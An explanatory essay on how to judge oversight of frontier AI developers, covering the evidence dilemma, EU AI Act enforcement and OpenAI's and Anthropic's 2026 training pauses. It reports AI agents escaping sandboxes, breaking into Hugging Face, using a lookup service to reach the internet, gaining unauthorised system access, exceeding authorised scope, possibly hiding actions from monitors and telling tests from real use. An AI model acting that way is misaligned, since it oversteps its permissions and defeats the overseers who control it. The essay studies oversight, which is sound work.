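# Judging oversight of AI developers before its results are known

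## Why the results of oversight are hard to see

Oversight of AI developers means watching, questioning and, where the overseer has the power, constraining a developer's decisions. The overseer is independent of the people who make those decisions, and may be a regulator, a company's board or one of its committees, or an outside assessor. A single act of oversight is called an intervention, such as a demand for documents, an audit, a condition on a release, a pause or a ban. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and do research.

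Government oversight of this sort has a long history. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes banking as his model. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview staff at every level, look at new products before they go on sale and order changes when something worries them. Wills says this arrangement consists of robust powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. He adds that regulation can fail by unduly stifling innovation or by not reducing the risk.

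Government regulation is law, so it binds developers whether or not they agree. For example, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A board oversees managers from within the company, and its directors might refuse to approve a model's release until engineers have repaired a weakness in its safeguards. In outside assessment, a developer might give an independent testing group access to an unreleased model, and the group would try to make it assist a cyberattack and report what happened. These kinds of oversight can overlap. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that EU law requires developers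 of very capable models to have external experts test them, as reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

An overseer has to base its decisions on what it can know at the time, and luck affects what follows. A regulator that approves a release after thorough testing may still see a disaster caused by a flaw that no available test could have found. Another regulator may approve a model without examining it and see nothing go wrong. The first regulator made the better decision but got the worse outcome. Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could know at the time. Hindsight bias is believing, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists have demonstrated both biases in experiments.

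Luck matters less when there are many cases. A city can judge its restaurant inspectors by counting food poisonings across thousands of kitchens, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. Oversight of frontier AI can't be judged this way, at least not yet, because serious harms are rare, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention, effects arrive late, and AI systems change before enough data accumulate.

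### Four obstacles

Some harms from AI are common enough to study. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence for harms from AI-generated media robust. For the risks of future capabilities, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. The results are hard to see when an overseer's main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because there will hopefully be no catastrophes to count.

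The next best measure would be a count of near misses, events that exposed a failure of safeguards but caused far less harm than they could have. That count is also incomplete. Virkkunen told ECO that developers send the Commission incident reports, but that it lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that an incident without measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline under EU law. A low count may therefore only mean that incidents went unreported.

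Even a complete record would not show what would have happened without the intervention. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues recount. If no such attack follows, the safeguards may have stopped one, or it could be that nobody tried or that those who tried could not get the materials. The record would look the same in each case. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what society already lives with from older technology such as search engines. This is the right quantity to care about, but measuring it requires comparing the world with AI to the world without it, and only one of these can be observed. The drawbacks of oversight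 are hard to see for the same reason, since a useful product that a company dropped because of a rule leaves as little trace as an attack that a rule prevented.

Delay makes the results of oversight even harder to see. The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the power to enforce them a year after that. Anyone who asks in December 2026 whether enforcement has made models safer has only four months of enforcement to judge by. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings within months, but none of the early ones produced a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms still took compliance more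 seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. If he is right, that was an intermediate sign, an observable change that comes before any final outcome, but he does not measure it.

By the time the data come in, they may describe systems that nobody uses any more. Bengio and colleagues reported that, within a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Their evidence stopped in December 2025, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they meant systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way back. Later that year, some 700 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This doesn't refute the February judgement, which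 concerned a much more extreme scenario, but a regulator relying on that judgement by the autumn would have been using evidence about older systems.

Testing each new model before release is of limited help because the tests are not dependable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on the tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. They also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A good record for one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next.

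### The evidence dilemma

Together these obstacles produce what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks bad policy and waiting for proof risks acting too late. An earlier edition of their report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) stresses that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies.

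These complaints call for different evidence. An unnecessary measure guards against a harm that would never have happened. An ineffective one addresses a real harm but fails to reduce it. A rule is entrenched if it stays in force and keeps imposing burdens after people have learned that it does not work. People who favour light oversight can make any of these complaints, and those who favour early intervention can reply that a bad rule can usually be repealed, whereas some harms are irreversible. The strength of that reply depends on how easy the rule in question is to repeal in practice.

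Bommasani and colleagues think that prediction can partly stand in for experience. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. The example is sound but rather favourable to their case, because predictions about nuclear weapons draw on well-established physics. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and the evaluation of AI models as lacking rigour. Forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other industries are still evidence about AI, but weaker evidence than the bomb example suggests.

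A more modest response is to choose interventions that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. Ziosi presents California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, as an attempt to do this. Such measures reduce the downside of acting early, since overseers can learn from required reports even if the feared harm never occurs. But overseers still have to decide what to do about a release next month that looks dangerous.

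### How much a quiet year proves

The case for waiting depends on how quickly the evidence would arrive. A hypothetical example, with assumptions more favorable than real conditions, gives a rough idea of the speed.

Suppose that serious incidents occur at an average rate of 0.4 a year without effective oversight and 0.2 a year with it. If incidents strike independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−λt). A clean year then has a probability of about 67% without effective oversight and 82% with it. Clean years are the normal result either way, which is why one of them proves so little. To find how strongly a clean year favours "the oversight works", divide one probability by the other:

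e^(−0.2) / e^(−0.4) = e^0.2 ≈ 1.22

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this factor. Someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 1.22 to 1, or about 55%. Ten clean years multiply the odds by e^2, about 7.4, and bring the belief to about 88%, while reaching 95% takes nearly fifteen years.

Less friendly assumptions slow the learning down considerably. The table, also invented, starts from 50% each time.

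| Assumption | Belief after 1 clean year | Belief after 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of 0.4 and 0.2 a year, every incident comes to light | 55% | 88% |
| Same rates, but only half of incidents come to light | 52% | 73% |
| Incidents ten times rarer (0.04 and 0.02 a year) | 50.5% | 55% |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because the gravest harms are presumably the rarest. For those harms, ten years without an incident provide about as much evidence as one year did in the original example.

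Bad news should also be interpreted cautiously. A year with exactly one incident multiplies the odds that the oversight is effective by about 0.61, which lowers a 50% belief to 38%. That is a bigger change than a year without incidents produces, but it is far from showing that the oversight failed, because under these rates at least one incident would still occur in about 18% of years with effective oversight.

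All of this assumes that the models, the number of people using them and the overseer's conduct stayed much the same throughout the ten clean years. If only the last two years involved systems resembling today's, only those two would count, and the belief would be 60%.

### Who can intervene as of December 2026

The European Commission has detailed legal powers over general-purpose AI models, and has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Christoph describes these powers as a graduated sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

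If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office may evaluate the model. Article 92 in the European Commission's text also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, roughly the risks of large-scale harm that come with the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

Under *Article 93* in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request that a developer meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A developer may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,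 according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The Next Web notes that the Act's duties for the most capable models apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in chiefly to an internal research model it never released. If that reading of the Act is right, the Commission's powers are weakest before release, when the most alarming incident of the year began.

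So far the Commission has used only its mildest enforcement power, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

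On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, asking how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also reports an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up with the full range of powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are possible. Press coverage up to early December shows no fine or formal proceeding against a developer under these powers.

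In the United States, SB 53 relies on developers to disclose their safety practices and on state bodies to check those disclosures. Ziosi notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Virkkunen said that several American states were already investigating.

Company boards can oversee things the Commission may be unable to reach, including training runs and models that are never released, because their authority over management doesn't depend on a product being on sale. But they rely heavily on what management tells them. Invited assessors see only what the developer agrees to show them, though in an embedded assessment this can be close to what an employee sees. They can only give advice unless their agreement gives them more power.

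## Stating what an intervention should change, and by when

An overseer can have every power it needs and still never learn whether using it helped. If a regulator orders a pause "for safety" and says no more, almost anything that follows can count as success. A quiet year suggests that the pause worked, and an incident suggests that it was needed. To avoid this, the overseer should write down what it expects before it acts. The statement needs eight items:

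1. The harm, described narrowly enough that people could later agree on whether it occurred.
2. The causal steps that lead to the harm.
3. The step that the intervention changes.
4. The counterfactual, including anything the developer was going to do anyway.
5. The intermediate signs that the overseer expects, each with a date.
6. The expected costs, and who will bear them.
7. The finding that would count against the intervention.
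8. The date on which the intervention expires or someone must review it.

Suppose a regulator fears that AI agents will escape from a test environment and attack outside companies. To do that, an agent has to look for a way out, find a gap in the network and get through it before anyone notices. An order to cut test environments off from the internet should close the gaps, so fewer break-outs should succeed in staged tests. An order to hire a monitoring team should produce faster alarms but might not change the number of break-outs. A regulator who wrote down only the harm wouldn't know which of these to measure. If the developer was going to cut off the internet a month later anyway, the order gained one month of protection.

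*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for anyone who claims to control a frontier AI system. It asks for a named decision owner, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. It also asks companies to record a decision before acting on it. The named owner is worth adding to the eight items, since an unfavourable finding does little good if nobody has to respond to it. Support for the proposal comes from fifty older mechanisms in other fields, such as the referee in football, not from a trial at an AI company.

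The causal steps should also allow for how developers will react to the overseer's actions. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that firms reorganise their work to stay below regulatory thresholds, and that risks move from visible companies to obscure ones. He wants policymakers to keep what they knew beforehand separate from what they learned afterwards. Paz developed these principles while studying why engineering students drop out. He makes a reasonable argument that they transfer to AI, but has not shown that they work there.

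### Three practices to borrow from

Governments and scientists already write parts of this statement. In a regulatory impact assessment, officials describe a problem, compare several responses with doing nothing, and estimate the costs and benefits of each before adopting a rule. The assessment supplies the counterfactual and the costs. It becomes a formality when a minister has already chosen the rule and officials write the assessment to justify it, comparing it only with a few unworkable alternatives. A chosen rule is easier to justify this way when it addresses rare AI harms, because the estimated benefit depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and an analyst can get almost any answer by picking a convenient value. An honest analyst would give a range and state how low the probability must be before the rule stops being worth its cost.

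Pre-registration comes from science. Researchers publish their hypothesis, main outcome and analysis plan before they collect data, as medical researchers do in public registries of clinical trials. They do this partly because a useless treatment can look effective by chance if they check enough measures. If the chance is 5% on each of twenty independent measures, the chance that the treatment looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A regulator who tracks twenty indicators after a pause and reports the best one has the same problem.

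Pre-registration fails if the promised outcome is vague ("a stronger safety culture") or if nobody compares the final report with the original plan. Developers might also train for the announced test. An overseer could reduce this risk by giving the details to an independent body to keep sealed, and publishing them later.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This puts the burden of argument on those who want to keep the rule, which addresses Ziosi's worry about entrenched policies. But renewal can become a habit. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending others until 2020. Those renewals may have been justified, but an expiry date alone doesn't make lawmakers look at evidence. Lawmakers may also let a useful rule against a rare harm lapse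 after a few years without incident, even though those years are weak evidence that the rule is unnecessary. It is better to tie renewal to the intermediate signs.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows how much of this statement a company published without being required to. The pause was self-imposed, so it was not oversight in the strict sense, but a regulator ordering the same pause would have needed to state the same items.

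On 7 August, OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, its next major model, until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because early signs suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, its policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

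OpenAI reported on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted that run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

| Item | What OpenAI had published by 1 September | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe cyberattacks, by people misusing a model or by a model acting without permission | How likely or how large |
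| Causal steps | Models may learn to cheat, deceive or gain unauthorised access; monitoring had not covered every run that used tools | The order of the steps, and which matter most |
| Step changed | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training | Which of these required training to stop |
| Counterfactual | Nothing about the pause | What would have happened if OpenAI had upgraded its safeguards while training continued |
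| Intermediate signs | An aim of raising alerts within 30 minutes; test results for Astra | Dates, and pass marks chosen beforehand |
| Costs | "Great cost" and delays to research; monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers | A total, and the length of the delay to Astra |
| Finding against it | Nothing | What would have shown the pause to be needless or too short |
| Review or expiry | A general condition for restarting the largest run: more evidence of alignment | A date or a threshold |

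The missing counterfactual is the most serious gap. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards its products had at the time would have prevented the July break-in. If so, the most valuable change was probably to extend such safeguards to research, and the pause helped only to the extent that extending them required training to stop. There may have been good reasons to stop, such as the danger of running powerful models in an environment that engineers were still repairing, but OpenAI didn't spell them out.

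The test results are encouraging, but they are mostly evidence about Astra rather than the pause. In tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a scenario based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These figures compare two models, whereas judging the pause would require comparing the same training process before and after it. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of work. It published the results after the restart, so outsiders can't tell what score would have kept the run paused.

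Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the July hack, which does not include the cost of the pause. OpenAI was more open about how customers would be affected, warning that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work to defend against hackers.

OpenAI could have given exact thresholds to an outside assessor before restarting, even though it was dealing with an emergency and publishing them might help attackers. For the largest run, an adequate entry might have read (the figures are invented): "In at least 95 of 100 break-outs staged by 28 August, monitors raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops within ten minutes of every alert. If either condition is not met, the run stays on hold."

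### Why a safe restart proves little

The resumption of training is weak evidence that the August pause worked, because OpenAI decides when to resume and would probably have done so eventually even if the new safeguards were poor. The absence of incidents is not much better evidence. The paused runs could not cause an incident while they were switched off, and after the largest run restarted, 23 days passed before the incident that led to the next pause. At the invented incident rates used earlier, 0.4 and 0.2 a year, 23 days without an incident would raise a 50% belief that the safeguards work to 50.3%.

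Even this small gain assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic discovered only after scanning roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The incident of 20 September was more informative than the period without incidents before it. An internal OpenAI research model had to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The model found that the service for looking up internet addresses passed queries to the outside world, and used this to question a public chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The automatic stop then failed, and staff cancelled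 the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

The intermediate signs give a mixed result for the August measures, though they would count as a failure if the test were that "nothing happened". Detection comfortably met the 30-minute aim, but isolation failed and stopping the run took far too long. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, staff missed that limit by a wide margin.

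### The pauses since August

OpenAI paused frontier training again after the September incident and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later. Before restarting, it ran a more demanding test this time, setting teams of its own agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents succeeded in several ways, and that some escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The test is better evidence than a general assurance because it could have revealed failures and did. However, the word "trivially" means that OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

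There was little outside confirmation. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

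OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and will do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe what those safeguards would be. The restriction therefore has no end date and no test for lifting it.

OpenAI has moved towards writing down its reasons in advance. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every task in which a model acted as an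 agent in its research systems. The same article describes a central system that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. An outsider could test that figure, but it excludes the time people take to decide, which may explain much of the delay in September.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, for a more specific reason. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. It is fairly clear how shelving the model would help, since release would have spread the fault that the tests had found. But nobody can observe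 what a shelved model would have done in public, so the decision has to be judged on the test and the pass mark, and OpenAI has not announced a pass mark.

Anthropic's case shows why the scope of a pause matters. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, says that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because pausing some training environments is different from pausing a model. Counting pauses is therefore a bad way to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

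Anthropic set better terms for its next delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft. He promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

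That amounts to both a condition for continuing, as OpenAI had given for its largest run in August, and a review date, which OpenAI's announcement lacked. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also noted that six weeks is a substantial delay when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. He didn't define satisfactory progress. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, but this measures work done and gives little indication of how many remain.

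OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses one. This would settle in advance when a developer must stop and justify itself. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published values come from internal code that outsiders can't check, and that its chief scientist admits such values are hard to compare between companies. For now, then, outsiders could not measure perplexity independently.

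### Trying a policy out in a simulation

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, but researchers can try to simulate it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market with six AI providers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, four types of funder, a media actor and 51 groups of consumers. Language models make the organisations' strategic decisions in one version, and fixed rules make them in another. In each of 40 monthly rounds, providers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The regulator sees only public information, such as scores and incident reports, and responds in escalating steps.

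Dave and colleagues used this market to compare benchmarks (standard tests) with public questions and weighting to benchmarks with private ones. They measured the gap between a provider's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs the benchmark best matches. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which skills the hidden weights rewarded.

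A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A model scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for communication, and its users care about both equally, so their satisfaction is 0.70. A public test that gives coding 70% of the weight scores the model at 0.78, which is 0.08 too high. If a private test lowers coding's weight to 60%, the score falls to 0.74 and the gap halves. If it raises the weight to 80%, the score becomes 0.82 and the gap grows to 0.12. A regulator who had assumed that keeping a test private was enough to make it more accurate would learn from this second result that it isn't.

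The simulation cannot show whether these effects occur in the real market, or how large they are. Dave and colleagues call it a "hypothesis generator" and note that the gap depends partly on their modelling choices, such as setting the consumers' needs by hand. They did not compare regulatory policies, because the choice they varied is one the evaluator makes.

The limits would be more serious for a question about oversight. The model's designers built in the assumption that spending on safety makes incidents less likely, so any policy that pushed providers to spend more on safety would tend to look effective, even if real companies spent the money on paperwork. Running the simulation a thousand times would not reveal the error. A regulator could still use such a model to find which assumptions reverse the result when changed one at a time. If a policy's benefit disappears once the model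 no longer assumes that safety spending prevents incidents, the regulator should list that link among the causal steps and choose an intermediate sign that would test it within months.

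## Weighing a needless intervention against a missed one

After an overseer has written down the harm, the causal steps and the drawbacks of acting, it still has to decide whether to act, and it can make two kinds of mistake. A needless intervention targets an activity that would have caused no serious harm. A missed intervention is a failure to act against an activity that does cause serious harm, when acting could have reduced it. Acting on weaker evidence leads to more needless interventions and fewer missed ones. How many of each an overseer should accept depends on how bad their consequences are.

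### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an activity causes the harm if nobody intervenes, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the share of it that the intervention would avert, and *C* the cost of intervening, which society pays whether or not the danger was real. Without the intervention, the expected loss is *pH*. With it, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*H* + *C*. Intervening is better when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

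p × r × H > C, or equivalently p > C / (r × H)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator is considering whether to impose a condition on a release. The condition would cost $0.5 billion, mostly through delay. If the harm occurred, it would be $20 billion, and the condition would avert 25% of it, or $5 billion. The condition is therefore worth imposing when the chance of harm is above a threshold of 0.5 / 5, or 10%. If the regulator puts that chance at 11%, it should impose the condition, even though the condition will prove needless in 89% of such cases.

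A needless intervention wastes $0.5 billion. Missing a needed one saves that $0.5 billion but allows $5 billion of harm, for a net loss of $4.5 billion. The regulator would therefore break even if it made nine needless interventions for each one that averted the harm.

People tend to argue about *p* and *H* and forget *r*. If the same condition averted only 2% of the harm, the threshold would be 125%, so no probability could justify imposing it. An audit has an *r* close to zero if nobody acts on its findings, however serious the danger it examines.

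### Adding a warning test

Regulators usually know more about a class of models than about the one in front of them. Suppose that 5% of the models a regulator sees are dangerous, meaning that they would cause the $20 billion harm. Since 5% is below the threshold, intervening against every model would be a mistake. But the regulator also has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would produce these results:

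| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of flagged models are dangerous (40 of 135). That is well above 10%, so the regulator should intervene against every flagged model. About 1.2% of unflagged models are dangerous, so the regulator should leave those alone. This is the best policy available, but it still results in 95 needless interventions and 10 missed ones, and a critic could use either set of cases to make the regulator look incompetent.

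The test is still very valuable. Intervening 135 times costs $67.5 billion and averts $200 billion of harm, a net gain of about $130 million per model tested.

The answer depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1% are dangerous, a flagged model has about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify intervening. Intervention breaks even when about 1.4% of models are dangerous. Two people can therefore agree about the test, the harm and the cost, and still disagree about a flagged model because one thinks dangerous models are rarer.

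Bengio and colleagues note that some models can distinguish a test from real use, so the test's accuracy is also uncertain. If this ability cut the detection rate to 40%, a flag would still justify intervening, but the regulator would miss 30 dangerous models instead of 10.

### When it pays to wait

In practice, a regulator can often hold an activity back, learn more and decide later, although the discussion so far has assumed that it must decide now or never. Waiting is most valuable when the harm would be irreversible, because the regulator can still allow the activity later but may be unable to undo the damage once it has allowed it.

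Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be seriously harmful (a "disaster"), in which case some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

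In their illustration, the chance that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 13%, and after twenty, to about 8%. A sector should switch once the extra output from switching now is greater than the expected loss from a disaster. This is the same threshold rule as before, except that the loss is multiplied by the chance of getting stuck, which they set at one half.

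The best path is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes a short delay a smaller loss compared with the long future it protects. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

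In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, which is a reason to have an overseer at all. When regulators cannot tailor a tax to each sector, the model supports temporarily banning the new technology in the most dangerous sectors and leaving the others free to adopt it. It's less useful for deciding whether to allow a particular release next month, since it describes adoption across an economy over decades. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

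In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives with time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans thinks some harms show up only in use, in which case the regulator learns nothing about them by waiting.

His own model has two periods, and the more people use AI in the first, the likelier it is that any harm comes to light before the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who expected to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the planner can learn from use and can reverse course, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because one bad period is an acceptable price for finding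 out. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption makes sense only up to about 15%. (The 39% follows from Gans's expected payoff. The formula printed in his January 2024 draft has a minus sign where that payoff implies a plus.)

Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about whether laboratory tests can find a harm and whether anyone can undo it. Releasing a chatbot that gives bad tax advice is a reasonable way to learn because the company can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

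Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and the passage of time. They recommend a cap on how far a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or holds steady as evidence comes in. Limiting scale now also preserves the option of halting later. They prove that, in their model, such a cap gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator that doesn't know how the developer learns or how far the developer's interests differ from society's.

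A tax without a hard limit puts no upper bound on losses in the worst case. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) describes that case as a developer that stays just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. But the paper's case for a hard limit rests on a model with a single developer, whose scale the regulator can measure and restrict. If several developers compete, a limit on one may simply send the work elsewhere.

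### Where the rule breaks down

The threshold rule requires a probability, and experts may disagree about it by a factor of thirty. One response is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this method for rules that a regulator must fix before knowing how well safety research will work. For each possible state of the technology, the paper measures how far each rule falls short of the best rule for that state. This shortfall is called "regret", and the paper selects the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

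In the earlier example, suppose one expert puts the chance of harm at 1% and another at 30%. If the regulator intervenes and the first expert is right, it loses $0.45 billion. If it does nothing and the second is right, it loses $1 billion. Intervening therefore has the smaller worst regret. But if the second expert had said 15%, doing nothing would have lost at most $0.25 billion, and the method would favor doing nothing. With only two options, the method amounts to averaging the highest and lowest estimates and comparing the result with the threshold. Anyone with an extreme opinion can decide the outcome, so the regulator should settle whose estimates count before it hears them.

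The rule also lets almost any intervention pass when the possible harm is extreme. If *H* is $100 trillion and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.002%. Opposite policies can then both pass, such as slowing down a careful developer to make its models safer and speeding it up so that a reckless rival doesn't get there first. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that imagining the end of the world should not by itself justify the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines it should also consider how people would respond. For extreme harms, the rule is better used to compare interventions by how much each reduces the danger for its cost and whether it might increase the danger in another way.

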